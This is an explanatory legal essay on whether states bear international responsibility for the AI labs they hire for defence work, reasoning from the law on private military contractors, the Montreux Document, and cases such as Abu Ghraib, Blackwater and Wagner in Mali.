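# Private military contractors as a precedent for state responsibility for the AI labs governments hire

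## Background: hired contractors, AI labs and the rules on state responsibility

Suppose several states agree not to train AI models above a certain size without first telling one another. A private AI company then trains such a model in secret, under a defence contract with one of those states. The company never signed the agreement, and no official or soldier trained the model. Whether the state has broken its promise depends on the law of state responsibility, a branch of international law. Lawyers have already argued at length over how its rules apply to the private companies that governments hire for military and security work. Governments now also hire AI companies for defence and intelligence work, and the same rules determine which of those companies' acts count as acts of the state.

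### Attribution and breach

The main text on state responsibility is a set of articles that the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, completed after more than fifty years of drafting. The ILC Articles are not a treaty, and they did not become binding when the UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001 and commended them to governments. They carry weight because international courts, tribunals and other bodies use them. Maddocks (2019), in *Outsourcing of Governmental Functions in Contemporary Conflict*, counts 154 citations of the Articles and their commentary by such bodies up to 2012. Several tribunals have also described the Articles as a statement of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

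Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an act or failure to act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution means legally treating conduct as the state's own. There is no general requirement that the government intended harm or that another state suffered damage. The International Law Commission (2007), in its commentary, gives the example of a treaty that obliges its parties to enact a uniform law. A party that fails to enact the law is in breach even if nobody can point to a loss. By the same reasoning, a secret training run could breach an AI agreement even if the model never hurt anyone. A government also cannot defend a breach by arguing that its own law allowed the conduct (Article 3), so a contract that is lawful at home is no defence under international law.

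Attribution does not by itself show a breach. Almost everything that soldiers do on duty is attributable to their state, and most of it is lawful. The commission writes that attribution "says nothing, as such, about the legality" of the conduct. If the secret training run were attributable to the government, that would establish only that the state had trained a model. Whether the state had broken its promise would depend on the wording of the agreement, such as how it measured size and what counted as telling the others.

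As a general rule, private conduct is not attributable to the state. The International Law Commission gives two reasons for this: responsibility should cover only conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and the law should recognise the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The rule holds even for companies that the state owns. In one case, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran, because there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. A supply contract is usually a weaker link than ownership, so a contract alone can hardly be enough to make the state responsible for what an AI lab does.

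The state may still be responsible for its own failures. In 1923 assassins on Greek territory killed several members of an international commission marking out the Greek-Albanian border. The jurists whom the League of Nations consulted replied that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue and try the criminal. In that situation the law attributes only the neglect to the state, and the killing remains a private act.

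### When conduct counts as the state's

Articles 4 to 11 set out when conduct counts as the state's. A state is not responsible for conduct outside this list unless it has given a specific undertaking or guarantee. Four of the eight articles matter most for hired companies. The rest deal with officials on loan from another state, acts that exceed authority, people who step in when the authorities have collapsed, and successful rebel movements.

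Article 4 covers state organs, meaning the bodies and people that are part of the state. Anything an organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state, however junior the organ. An arrest by a police officer is therefore an act of the state, even if the government declares in its own law that the police are independent.

Article 5 applies to a body that is not a state organ but that domestic law empowers to exercise some governmental authority, and only while the body is acting in that capacity. For example, a private railway company with police powers acts for the state when its officers use those powers, but not when it sells tickets.

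Article 8 covers private persons who act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The standard example is a government that sends "volunteers" on a mission into a neighbouring country while keeping them outside its army. Any one of the three links is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct that broke the obligation. How tight the control must be has long been disputed.

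Article 11 covers conduct that the state adopts afterwards as its own. After militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. The International Court of Justice held that this decision had turned the continuing occupation into an act of Iran. Verbal approval alone would not normally count as adoption.

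These articles place very different burdens on a state that complains. Under Articles 4 and 5, it need not prove that anybody ordered the act, because attribution rests on the actor's status or legal powers. Under Article 8, it must prove a real connection between the government and the specific conduct. The Claims Tribunal, in a passage the International Law Commission quotes, said a claimant must identify "with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". This is hard to do from outside when the contract is classified.

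A more specific text, the Montreux Document of 2008, covers military contractors. In it, 17 states restated their existing obligations, and it describes four ways a contractor's conduct can be attributed to a state. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, in *The Montreux Document*, presents it as a practical answer to the legal questions these companies raise that creates no new obligations.

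### What military contractors do

A military contractor is a private company that sells military or security services. Legal texts use the longer name "private military and security company", or PMSC. The popular image is of an armed guard, but Maddocks sorts the work into four groups, and only some of it involves weapons:

- Base support includes food, waste management and recreation for deployed troops. Contractors did much of this in the Balkans.
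- Equipment and logistics work includes servicing weapons systems and vehicles and controlling ammunition. About a third of the civilians under contract to support US operations in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2017 did logistics and maintenance.
- Security work means guarding people, convoys and buildings, often in places where the armed forces alone once did the job.
- Operational roles have a direct effect on the operation itself. Executive Outcomes and Sandline International fought for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone in the 1990s. Companies no longer openly offer combat, but the United States has hired contractors to interrogate prisoners, analyse intelligence and operate military equipment.

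Whether a contractor's conduct is attributed to the state depends partly on the type of work. Interrogating a prisoner may well be an exercise of governmental authority, while running a canteen is not. This is one reason the legal literature so often discusses the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where contractors worked as interrogators. Maddocks considers the nature of the function crucial under Article 5 but admits that governmental functions are not easy to distinguish from others.

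Private security, the contentious work, was a small part of what contractors did in Iraq. In 2008, the US Congressional Budget Office reported in *Contractors' Support of U.S. Operations in Iraq* that more than half of the roughly 149,000 people on Defense Department contracts there did base support, and another fifth worked in construction. Estimates of the number of private security staff in the country, across all clients, ranged from 25,000 to 30,000.

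The use of contractors grew steeply after the 1991 Gulf War. The table compares the ratios in the CBO study with those Maddocks cites.

| Conflict | Contractors to military personnel, CBO | Contractors to military personnel, cited by Maddocks |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 1 to 5 | no figure |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 1 to 55 | 1 in 60 |
| Balkans | 1 to 1 | 1 in 10 in Bosnia, 1 in 2 in Kosovo |
| Iraq | 1 to 1 (early 2008) | 1.5 to 1 (2006) |

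The two sets of figures differ on the Balkans, and CBO warns that historical counts are sparse and inexact. Both show the same rise, but starting from the 1991 Gulf War makes it look steeper than it was. The Saudi government provided a great deal of the support for US forces in that war, and the CBO count leaves out the people who delivered it. Earlier wars also relied on civilians far more than the Gulf War count would lead one to expect, with a ratio of civilians to military personnel of 1 to 7 in the Second World War and 1 to 2.5 in Korea. The scale was new in Iraq, with at least 190,000 contractor personnel in the region, and so was the spread of contractors into security work that soldiers had traditionally done.

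The growth had several causes. Armies shrank after the Cold War, while the deployments to Bosnia, Iraq and Afghanistan lasted for years. Maddocks adds that military personnel often lacked the skills to operate sophisticated equipment, a cause that applies at least as strongly to AI. Limits on troop numbers may also have contributed. Peters (2021), in *Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Afghanistan and Iraq*, cites the 2017 testimony of General John Nicholson, then the US commander in Afghanistan, that the Defense Department had to substitute contractors for soldiers to stay within its troop ceiling. Peters finds it hard to tell from the numbers whether it did so.

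In late 2020 there were 22,562 contractors and about 4,000 US troops in Afghanistan, a ratio of more than five to one, although only about 8 per cent of the contractors were armed guards. Contractor numbers have since fallen across US Central Command's area, which includes the Middle East and Central Asia. Peters reports 43,809 there for late 2020, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports about 20,356 for early 2025.

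### Why lawyers compare AI labs with contractors

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can draft a letter or summarise an intelligence file, so a lab can sell a military customer much the same technology that it sells to everyone else. The US military quickly became a large customer. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for national security work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described close cooperation with the same four companies, based on records that The Intercept had sued to obtain. These relationships can also end quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that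 in September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

The comparison with military contractors began before these deals. The Stimson Center's *Private Actors, State Responsibility* (2024) drew on the private security industry for lessons about regulating companies in cyberspace. Two years later, Mouratidi's *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies* compared the two industries for military AI. No treaty directly binds either kind of company, so the binding obligations rest on the states that hire them. Both sell something close to a service. A military can store a shell after delivery, but an AI system still needs monitoring, retraining and feedback from its users. Some states would like to take over this upkeep but admit that they lack the expertise, so the supplier's staff stay, often inside military units. Suppliers have done this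 before. IBM reportedly posted 250 employees to Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War to install and maintain data-processing equipment for the US military.

Mouratidi is at least as interested in the limits of the comparison. A guard who shoots a bystander commits an identifiable act at a known time and place. A lab influences a military operation largely through decisions about data, software design and interfaces, many of them made in peacetime, before anyone knew where the system would be used. Those decisions shape how commanders see the battlefield without amounting to a use of force. The existing rules for contractors fit this poorly. The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, a voluntary code from 2010, arguably extends to companies that supply military AI, since it includes operational support and intelligence. But *AI Broke the Code* (Opinio Juris,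 2025) describes its seventy provisions as dealing with matters such as firearms, detention and incident reporting.

In many cases the contractor precedent will not be needed. When a state's own organ uses an AI system, Article 4 attributes the conduct to that state, whatever software carried out the individual action. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) makes this argument for cyber weapons and applies Article 8 only to deployment through a non-state actor. By the same reasoning, a state is responsible for its air force's strikes even if the air force picks its targets with a lab's model. The precedent matters when the company's own people run or adapt the system, or when the lab itself does what is forbidden, as in the secret training run. A state that complained about that training run would have to rely on Article 5, 8 or 11, unless the lab was a state organ.

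## The Montreux Document and its four routes to attribution

In September 2008 the United States, China, Iraq and 14 other states agreed by consensus on the Montreux Document, which applies the general rules of attribution to hired military companies. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had begun the work in early 2006, when contractors were highly visible in Iraq. Many people then believed that these companies worked in a "legal void", according to the ICRC's *Speaking law to business* (2018). Government experts met several times before the adoption and consulted the industry and civil society groups.

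The 17 states included the United States and the United Kingdom, which hired contractors, and Afghanistan, Angola, Iraq and Sierra Leone, where contractors had worked. The preface takes no position on whether states should use such companies at all, which probably made agreement easier.

### A restatement with 61 supporters

Part One of the document consists of 27 statements of existing legal obligations, and Part Two recommends good practices, such as licensing and monitoring. In the preface, the states wrote that the text is not legally binding and neither limits nor enhances their obligations under international law. A government therefore cannot breach the Montreux Document itself. If it ignores a statement in Part One, it may breach the treaty or customary rule behind that statement, but ignoring a good practice in Part Two does not necessarily breach any rule.

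Endorsement still has a legal use. Buzatu and Siebens (2024), in *Defining State Responsibility for Private Military Security Companies (PMSCs)*, argue that a state that endorses the document publicly confirms that it reads its existing obligations as the document does. Such a state would find it hard to argue later that the law does not reach its contractors. Buzatu and Siebens prefer this method to a new treaty and cite the UN Mercenary Convention as a warning. Negotiations on that treaty began in the late 1970s, but it entered into force only in 2001. It has been ratified by 37 states and has had little or no enforcement.

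Joining the Montreux Document is far easier. A government sends Switzerland a short diplomatic note saying that it supports the text, and DCAF, the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, offers a template. *Commentary on Part I of the Montreux Document* (2015) reports 51 supporting states, and the Council of Europe's *Addressing risks to human rights and the rule of law* (2025) reports 61 as of December 2025. The European Union, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe also support it, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers has agreed that the Council should do the same. Support is wide but heavily European, since 39 of the 61 states are members of the Council of Europe.

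There is less evidence on what endorsement changes in practice. Buzatu and Siebens cite research by Charlotte Penel and Ulrich Petersohn that links the document to less violence against civilians, but they do not explain how the research separated the document's effect from other causes. They also report that the Montreux Document Forum, which supporters set up in 2014 to help one another apply the text, had held no in-person meetings since 2021.

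### Contracting, territorial and home states

The document sorts obligations by a state's relationship to the company:

- The contracting state directly hires the company. The definition also covers subcontracts between military contractors, "as appropriate".
- The territorial state is the one on whose territory the company operates.
- The home state is the one where the company is registered or incorporated. If the company has its principal place of management elsewhere, that other state is the home state.

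All three states must do what they can to make the company respect international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. They must also meet their human rights obligations and provide for the punishment of serious crimes. The contracting state also remains bound by its own obligations when it outsources work, and it may not outsource tasks that humanitarian law reserves for state agents, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp.

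Part One deals with attribution only in its section on contracting states. A home or territorial state that fails to act is responsible for its own failure rather than for the contractor's actions. Greece would have been responsible in the same way in 1923 if it had neglected to pursue the assassins. Buzatu and Siebens blur this difference when they write that responsibility for contractors' actions lies with all three kinds of state.

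When the US government hires an American lab that runs its model in an American data centre, the United States fills all three roles. Different states can fill them when the work crosses borders. Suppose a British ministry hires an American lab, and the lab runs the model from Norway for British troops in a fourth country. The United Kingdom is the contracting state and the United States is the home state. It is less clear whether the lab "operates" in Norway, in the fourth country or in both, because the drafters were thinking of companies that send people. The document's reference to subcontracts could also matter, since a lab may supply a military customer through another company.

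### The four routes in Statement 7

Under Statement 7, signing a contract does not in itself make the contracting state responsible for a contractor's violations. The state is responsible only where the violations are attributable to it under customary law. They can be violations of humanitarian law, human rights law "or other rules of international law", and the last phrase is wide enough to include an agreement on AI training. Statement 8, on reparations, mentions only humanitarian and human rights law, but this omission has little effect because the general law of state responsibility requires a state to repair the injury caused by any of its wrongful acts.

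The statement then gives four situations in which attribution follows.

Paragraph 7(a) covers contractor staff whom the state has incorporated into its regular armed forces under its own legislation. They are then legally soldiers, and Article 4 of the ILC Articles covers them as state organs. A lab employee who is also a reserve officer would qualify while on duty, but the rest of the lab would not.

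Paragraph 7(b) covers staff who belong to organised armed forces, groups or units "under a command responsible to the State". This wording closely follows the definition of armed forces in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The test is who commands the unit, so formal enrolment is not necessary. A company that fights as part of an army's chain of command could meet this test, but a lab whose engineers answer to their own managers ordinarily would not.

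The remaining routes are delegated authority, in 7(c), and instructions, direction or control, in 7(d). They correspond to ILC Articles 5 and 8, and they are the most likely routes for a lab that remains a private company. The Montreux Document adds to each an explanation in brackets that the ILC Articles do not contain. The table compares the wording.

| Route | ILC Articles | Bracketed explanation in Statement 7 |
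|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | "empowered by the law of that State" to exercise governmental authority | "formally authorized by law or regulation" to do work that state organs normally do |
| Instructions | "in fact acting on the instructions of" the state | the state "has specifically instructed the private actor's conduct" |
| Direction or control | "under the direction or control of" the state | "actual exercise of effective control" over the conduct |

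Statement 7 does not mention conduct that a state later adopts as its own, which Article 11 covers. Such conduct can still be attributed to the state, because the words "in particular" at the start of the list show that it is not exhaustive.

### Whether the bracketed words narrow the rule

On delegated authority, the requirement of formal authorisation adds less than it seems to, because the International Law Commission's commentary already calls Article 5 a narrow category and requires domestic law to authorise the conduct specifically as an exercise of public authority. The requirement matters more where the only legal basis is a contract signed under a general procurement law. A complaining state could argue under Article 5 that the procurement law and the contract together empowered the company. Citing the Montreux wording, the hiring state can readily answer that no law or regulation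 gave the company any authority.

The phrase about functions that state organs normally perform is harder to defend as a test. Army cooks are soldiers, so a literal reading would count running a contractor's canteen as governmental work. It would also exclude work that no government body has ever done. Private companies have trained most of the leading AI models, so a government could argue that its organs do not "normally" do such work. The commission's commentary avoids both results by relying on the content of the powers, how the state conferred them, their purpose and the company's accountability to the government.

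The words in brackets in 7(d) could change the outcome of a case. Suppose a ministry orders a lab to train the strongest model it can by June, and the lab exceeds an AI agreement's limit on the size of training runs. Under the commentary to Article 8, the lab's conduct is attributable to the state if the state directed the specific operation and the conduct was an integral part of it. A complaining state could argue that exceeding the limit was integral to the order. The ministry could cite 7(d) and reply that it never "specifically instructed" a run of that size.

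Article 8 does not specify how much control is necessary, and the commentary leaves that to be judged case by case. The Montreux Document adopts effective control, the strict test that the International Court of Justice used in 1986 in a case about US support for rebels in Nicaragua. It also requires the "actual exercise" of that control, so a contractual right of control that a government never uses would not be enough.

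There are good reasons to think none of this narrows the customary rule. The preface disclaims any change to the law, and Statement 7 defers to customary law. *Commentary on Part I of the Montreux Document* says the aim was to reaffirm existing obligations and clarify them "as far as was necessary". The ICRC left out the bracketed words when it restated the four routes in 2018, although a short summary would probably have dropped them anyway.

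Despite the disclaimer, a court could treat the endorsement of 61 states as evidence of what they accept as law, which is one basis of customary law alongside what states do. The bracketed text on effective control matches the test of the International Court of Justice, which the court applied again in 2007, so a hiring state that relied on that text would have strong legal support. The gloss on delegated authority has no comparable support, and a complaining state would do better to argue from Article 5 itself.

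### Whether a frontier lab is a military contractor

The Montreux Document, published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, defines military contractors as private businesses that provide military or security services, "irrespective of how they describe themselves". A lab that provides such services therefore meets the definition even if it calls itself a research company. The services "include, in particular" armed guarding, holding prisoners, maintaining and operating weapons systems, and advising or training "local forces and security personnel". The list is not exhaustive, so other services can also qualify.

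Lab engineers who maintain an armed drone's targeting software are maintaining a weapons system in the ordinary sense. A general-purpose model that summarises intelligence at headquarters is harder to classify as one. Mouratidi writes that states must review the legality of AI decision-support systems, as well as autonomous weapons, before using them. That suggests a close link between decision-support systems and weapons, but the duty of review covers any new means or method of warfare, a broader category than weapons systems.

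The reference to advice and training only partly fits embedded engineers. They teach military staff to use a model, but "local forces" suggests another country's army or police, and an American engineer on an American base is advising the forces of the hiring state. It is also not obvious that a model's recommendations count as the company's "advice". The wording allows that reading, but the drafters are very unlikely to have had it in mind in 2008.

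A lab that only licenses software looks more like an arms manufacturer than a contractor, and manufacturing is not on the list. If the lab also adapts and runs the model for the customer, the case for calling its work a military service is much stronger. The secret training run is the weakest fit, because the company is developing a product and may have no contact with troops.

Bernard (2025), in *Revisiting the International Regulation of Private Military and Security Companies*, accepts that the Montreux Document's list of services is open but finds it "overly narrow". He wants it to include operations in cyberspace. He contrasts it with the list in a draft UN instrument of March 2025, which includes intelligence, satellite surveillance, technical support to armed forces and any transfer of knowledge with military applications. He thinks the draft's list could cover the services of companies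 such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces. The draft's list would also cover many of the services that frontier labs provide to armed forces.

However, a lab does not have to be a military contractor for its conduct to be attributed to a state. Articles 5 and 8 apply to any private person or company, and Statement 7 only restates them for one industry. The conduct of a lab outside the Montreux definition could still be attributed to a state if the lab acted on the state's instructions or exercised authority the state had delegated to it. The definition matters more for the recommendations in Part Two, because a government could say they were never meant for AI suppliers that fall outside it.

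### Peacetime work and "comparable situations"

The document's full title limits it to operations "during armed conflict". Much of a lab's work for a government takes place before any conflict begins, and a secret training run might have no connection to one. The preface says that the obligations and good practices may also be instructive after a conflict and in "other, comparable situations", which it does not define. Alongside the reference to post-conflict situations, the phrase suggests places where violence is a real risk, and an ordinary data centre in a country at peace is not an obvious example.

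The preface adds that humanitarian law applies only during armed conflict, so only the statements that rest on other law carry over to peacetime. The ICRC notes, for example, that human rights law and other obligations remain relevant to private guards on ships even when there is no war. The customary rules on attribution also apply at all times. A state that complained about a peacetime training run could therefore use all four routes, but it would have to cite the customary rules as its authority and the Montreux Document only as an illustration.

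### The International Code of Conduct and its critics

The Montreux Document is addressed to states. The industry asked Switzerland for a way to hold companies themselves to account, and this led to the International Code of Conduct in 2010, which more than 700 companies signed. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) oversees the code by certifying and monitoring companies and hearing complaints. Under its *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2022), member companies endorse the Montreux principles. ICoCA's standards have more force when clients insist on them. Switzerland requires membership for certain security services abroad, and several other governments have similar policies for their own contractors.

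The Code shares the Montreux Document's understanding of what a contractor is, though it does not cover whether a company's conduct is attributable to a state. Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, criticised that understanding in *AI Broke the Code*, a 2025 Opinio Juris article, arguing that the Code remains tied to a "kinetic paradigm of risk" centred on the physical presence of armed people. Yet cloud platforms, satellite operators and data centres also shape military targeting. Lubin sees a large grey zone around products that move between civilian and military use, and he would define security services by their effects.

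Lubin's other main objection is that Article 25 of the Code overlooks the design stage. The article requires companies to take reasonable steps so that their goods and services "are not used to violate" human rights or humanitarian law. In Lubin's view, this assumes that a breach follows directly from the use of a tool, so he wants duties that begin with design and training. Statement 7(d) has a similar weakness when applied to labs, because a ministry will rarely have given specific instructions on the design choice that later caused the harm.

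ICoCA argues in *Ensuring Responsible Security in the Digital Age* (2025) that technology companies providing intelligence, cybersecurity or surveillance already fall within the Code's definition of a security provider, whatever they call themselves. That is a fair reading of the text, but the Code does not bind a lab that has never joined ICoCA. ICoCA also concedes that nobody had yet interpreted the Code with technology in mind, and it proposes a project to revise the Code.

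The two sides also disagree about whether participation in the Code is falling. Lubin describes a significant decline in participating states and companies, while ICoCA (2025) reports that company membership has grown by nearly 18 per cent a year since 2022. They may disagree partly because they use different starting points. ICoCA had 177 member and affiliate companies in late 2025, far fewer than the 700 that signed the original Code before any oversight body existed. It then had eight member governments, and ICoCA's *Shaping Private Security Governance in the Americas* (2026) reports that Belize and Panama have since joined.

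Changes to the rules have come more slowly. ICoCA has published a toolkit on the responsible use of technology, but in November 2025 it was still only considering revising the Code. A student research group it hosted had recommended adding AI and drones, and extending the definition to technology companies that test warfare technology in conflict areas. The Montreux states said in 2008 that they were ready to revise their own text in light of new developments, and Bernard thinks a review may now be necessary.

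The UN draft could go further than either text. Lubin notes that it would prohibit states from outsourcing combat, detention and interrogation, and that earlier versions also reserved intelligence collection for the state. Governments have not yet decided whether the instrument will be binding. The Council of Europe has asked its committee on crime problems to consider, in the 2028–2029 budget cycle, whether Europe needs its own instrument.

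## How attribution has worked for military contractors in practice

No international court appears to have held a state responsible for wrongdoing by a military company it hired. The leading judgments on private armed groups are the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling on the contra rebels in Nicaragua and its 2007 ruling on the Bosnian Serb forces that carried out the Srebrenica massacre. Freeman and Ghahremani's *Symposium on PMSCs* uses those two judgments to consider who was responsible for Russian contractors in Mali, and cites no ruling about a hired company.

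Two decisions come close to attributing a military contractor's conduct to a state. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice attributed the mining of Nicaraguan harbours to the United States because a US agency had paid and instructed the individuals it hired to lay the mines. The agency's orders were unusually clear. In 2003 the UN Human Rights Committee held Australia accountable for the treatment of two men in a privately run prison. The committee, which monitors a human rights treaty and is not a court, reasoned that a state remains bound by its treaty obligations when it contracts out detention and the use of force. This may mean that the company's conduct was Australia's own, or only that Australia had failed in its own duty to the prisoners.

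The record on military companies consists mostly of criminal trials and civil suits in national courts. These courts decide whether a guard or a company is liable, not whether the hiring state has committed an international wrong, although their files contain much of the evidence needed to decide that.

### Interrogators and interpreters at Abu Ghraib

In 2003 the US military held thousands of Iraqis at Abu Ghraib prison and was short of interrogators, so the government hired CACI Premier Technology, a Virginia company, to supply them. Another contractor, Titan, supplied interpreters. The fullest judicial account is the Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), which the federal appeals court issued in March and vacated in August for reasons unrelated to the facts. Between October and December 2003, CACI interrogators told military police to abuse detainees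 to make them talk in later interrogations. The abuse included sexual assault, attacks with dogs and long periods in stress positions. CACI's headquarters received reports of abuse in October and did nothing to stop it.

An order under the contract required CACI's interrogators to work "under the direction and control" of the Army's military intelligence chain of command. An organisation chart placed them in mixed "Tiger Teams" with soldiers, reporting to a military section leader. However, the Fourth Circuit found evidence of a command vacuum, in which the military supervised the contractors poorly and the contractors gave instructions to military police.

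The United States would be responsible for what the military police did even if CACI had never been there, because soldiers are state organs under Article 4. Attributing the contractors' conduct to the United States matters for what they added, such as their instructions to the police. Article 5 is the most promising basis for doing so. In Maddocks's example, a company runs a detention facility for a state, and Article 5 would attribute its employees' abuses to that state. If Article 5 covered the CACI interrogators, Article 7 would make their conduct attributable even if they had exceeded their authority.

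The United States could reply that its law denied CACI the authority that Article 5 requires. US procurement rules prohibit contractors from performing "inherently governmental functions", including the direction and control of intelligence operations, and CACI cited those rules in its appeal. This argument is weaker for the interrogations themselves, which the government had openly hired CACI to conduct.

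Article 8 is harder to use. The contract's wording supports a claim that the Army directed the interrogators, but the command vacuum suggests that the Army often did not exercise the control the contract gave it.

No state took the matter to an international court. Iraq was the most obvious state to do so, but the US-led Coalition Provisional Authority governed it until June 2004, and later Iraqi governments depended on American troops. Four former detainees sued CACI in the United States in 2008, and the trial court later dismissed one of them from the case. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents them, says in *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026) that theirs is the only suit by victims of US torture after the September 2001 attacks to have reached trial. The first jury could not agree. In November 2024 a second jury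 found CACI liable for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and awarded each of the three remaining plaintiffs $14 million.

The verdict was overturned in 2026. The men had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in US courts over violations of international law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that judges may not create new claims under the statute, leaving only those that correspond to three eighteenth-century offences: piracy, violation of safe conducts and infringement of ambassadors' rights. The Fourth Circuit's second *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026) opinion therefore reversed the judgment on 28 August and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore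 Historic Verdict* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court on 30 November to restore the verdict. Unless they succeed, CACI owes them nothing. In 2012 a successor company to Titan settled a separate suit by 71 former detainees for $5.28 million.

### Blackwater in Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater opened fire in Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle in Baghdad, and killed 17 Iraqis, by the Iraqi government's count. The FBI later concluded that at least 14 of the killings were unjustified. Blackwater was protecting US diplomats under a State Department contract.

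There is no public evidence that an American official ordered the Blackwater shooting, so a claim based on instructions would probably fail. A claim under Article 5 would be stronger, because soldiers and police normally do the work of protecting officials in a war zone. If Article 5 applied, the guards' conduct would be attributable to the United States even if they misused their authority. The United States could answer that bodyguards have no special public authority and may use force only in self-defence, as any private person may. No international court has ruled on these arguments in this case, because no state brought a claim.

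The legal response focused on the individual guards. A jury in Washington convicted four of them in 2014, one of murder and three of manslaughter. The guard convicted of murder was later retried and convicted again. To establish jurisdiction, prosecutors had to show that the guards' work for the State Department also supported the Defense Department's mission. The courts accepted this, but they were interpreting a statute about crimes abroad and did not say that the guards had acted as the state. Blackwater settled civil suits by Iraqi victims and their families in 2010 on confidential terms.

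President Trump pardoned all four guards in December 2020. UN experts on mercenaries objected that the pardons violated the United States' obligation to punish war crimes. A state making that claim would not have to attribute the shooting to the United States, because the alleged wrong was the United States' own failure to punish, and the president, a state organ, issued the pardons.

### Wagner and Africa Corps in Mali

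Mali and Russia both had close links to the contractors in Mali. Mali's military government brought in the Russian company Wagner in late 2021 and reportedly paid it $10 million a month. Wagner fighters operated alongside the Malian army, sometimes in Malian uniforms, and the joint operations reportedly included mass atrocities at Moura and elsewhere. After Wagner's mutiny in Russia in June 2023, President Putin said the state had paid the group more than 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion. Russia then created Africa Corps, which belongs to its defence ministry and has absorbed Wagner's operation in Mali. By some estimates, former Wagner personnel make up 75 to 80 per cent of Africa Corps.

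Freeman and Ghahremani, of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, apply each route to both states. The table shows their conclusions.

| Route | Russia | Mali |
|---|---|---|
| State organ (Article 4) | Unlikely for Wagner; a strong argument for Africa Corps | Unlikely for either group |
| Delegated authority (Article 5) | Doubtful for Wagner, because Russian law makes such companies criminal | Possible for Wagner if its contracts were valid under Malian law; too early to say for Africa Corps |
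| Instructions, direction or control (Article 8) | Little evidence that Russia directed operations in Mali | Possible, but only operation by operation |
| Later adoption (Article 11) | Russia adopted some of Wagner's conduct in Ukraine, but none in Mali | Mali took credit for some joint operations but did not adopt Wagner's conduct as a whole |

Article 5 has a perverse result in Russia's case, because a state that bans military companies but uses one anyway has given it no lawful authority, and so may escape a form of attribution that would apply to a state with a proper licensing system. Putin's statement about the money does not solve this problem. He was presumably referring to the war in Ukraine, and evidence of funding would not prove that Russia directed an operation in Mali.

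The evidence of Malian control is also mixed. In one alleged incident in 2023, Wagner fighters prepared to execute about thirty men at Diallassagou against the instructions of Malian commanders, until Mali's defence minister intervened. Freeman and Ghahremani treat this as the kind of effective control that supports attribution. The incident does show that the minister could stop Wagner when he chose to, but the fighters had first ignored the Malian officers on the spot. That he prevented this massacre is also little evidence of who controlled the massacres that did take place.

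Russia and Mali could both be responsible for the same conduct by Africa Corps, since Article 47 allows several states to answer for one wrongful act. If Russia has placed the force at Mali's disposal under exclusively Malian direction, however, its conduct would be attributable only to Mali. Exclusive Malian direction seems unlikely while Russia's military intelligence service oversees the force, although the terms of the arrangement are not public.

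In 2025, human rights groups filed a complaint against Mali at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights over Wagner's abuses. The court has no jurisdiction over Russia because Russia is not a party to the African Charter. If the judges reach the merits, they could rule on whether a government is responsible for foreign contractors who fight beside its army, or they could decide the complaint on Mali's own failure to protect people and investigate, without attributing Wagner's conduct to Mali.

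### Defences in American courts

Most of the detailed law on contractors who say they acted for the government comes from the United States. It starts with the 1940 Supreme Court case *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction*. A company had built dikes on the Missouri River for the government, and the work washed away part of a landowner's property. The court held that the company was not liable for carrying out the government's will if the government had validly authorised the work. Lawyers often call this "derivative sovereign immunity", because the contractor's protection from suit seems to derive from the government's.

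Contractors have a separate defence, preemption, when federal law displaces a claim under the law of an individual US state. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot had drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court protected manufacturers from such claims if the government had approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of the dangers. The Court contrasted this with an order for an air conditioner that specifies only the cooling capacity. Ordinary negligence law still applies there because the manufacturer can meet both the contract and the state's safety rules.

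Lower courts later expanded preemption for contractors in war zones. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* reports that an appeals court in Washington, D.C., used preemption in 2009 to reject state-law claims against CACI and Titan over Abu Ghraib. Under that court's test, a contractor was protected if it was integrated into combat activities over which the military retained command, whether or not the military had ordered the abuse.

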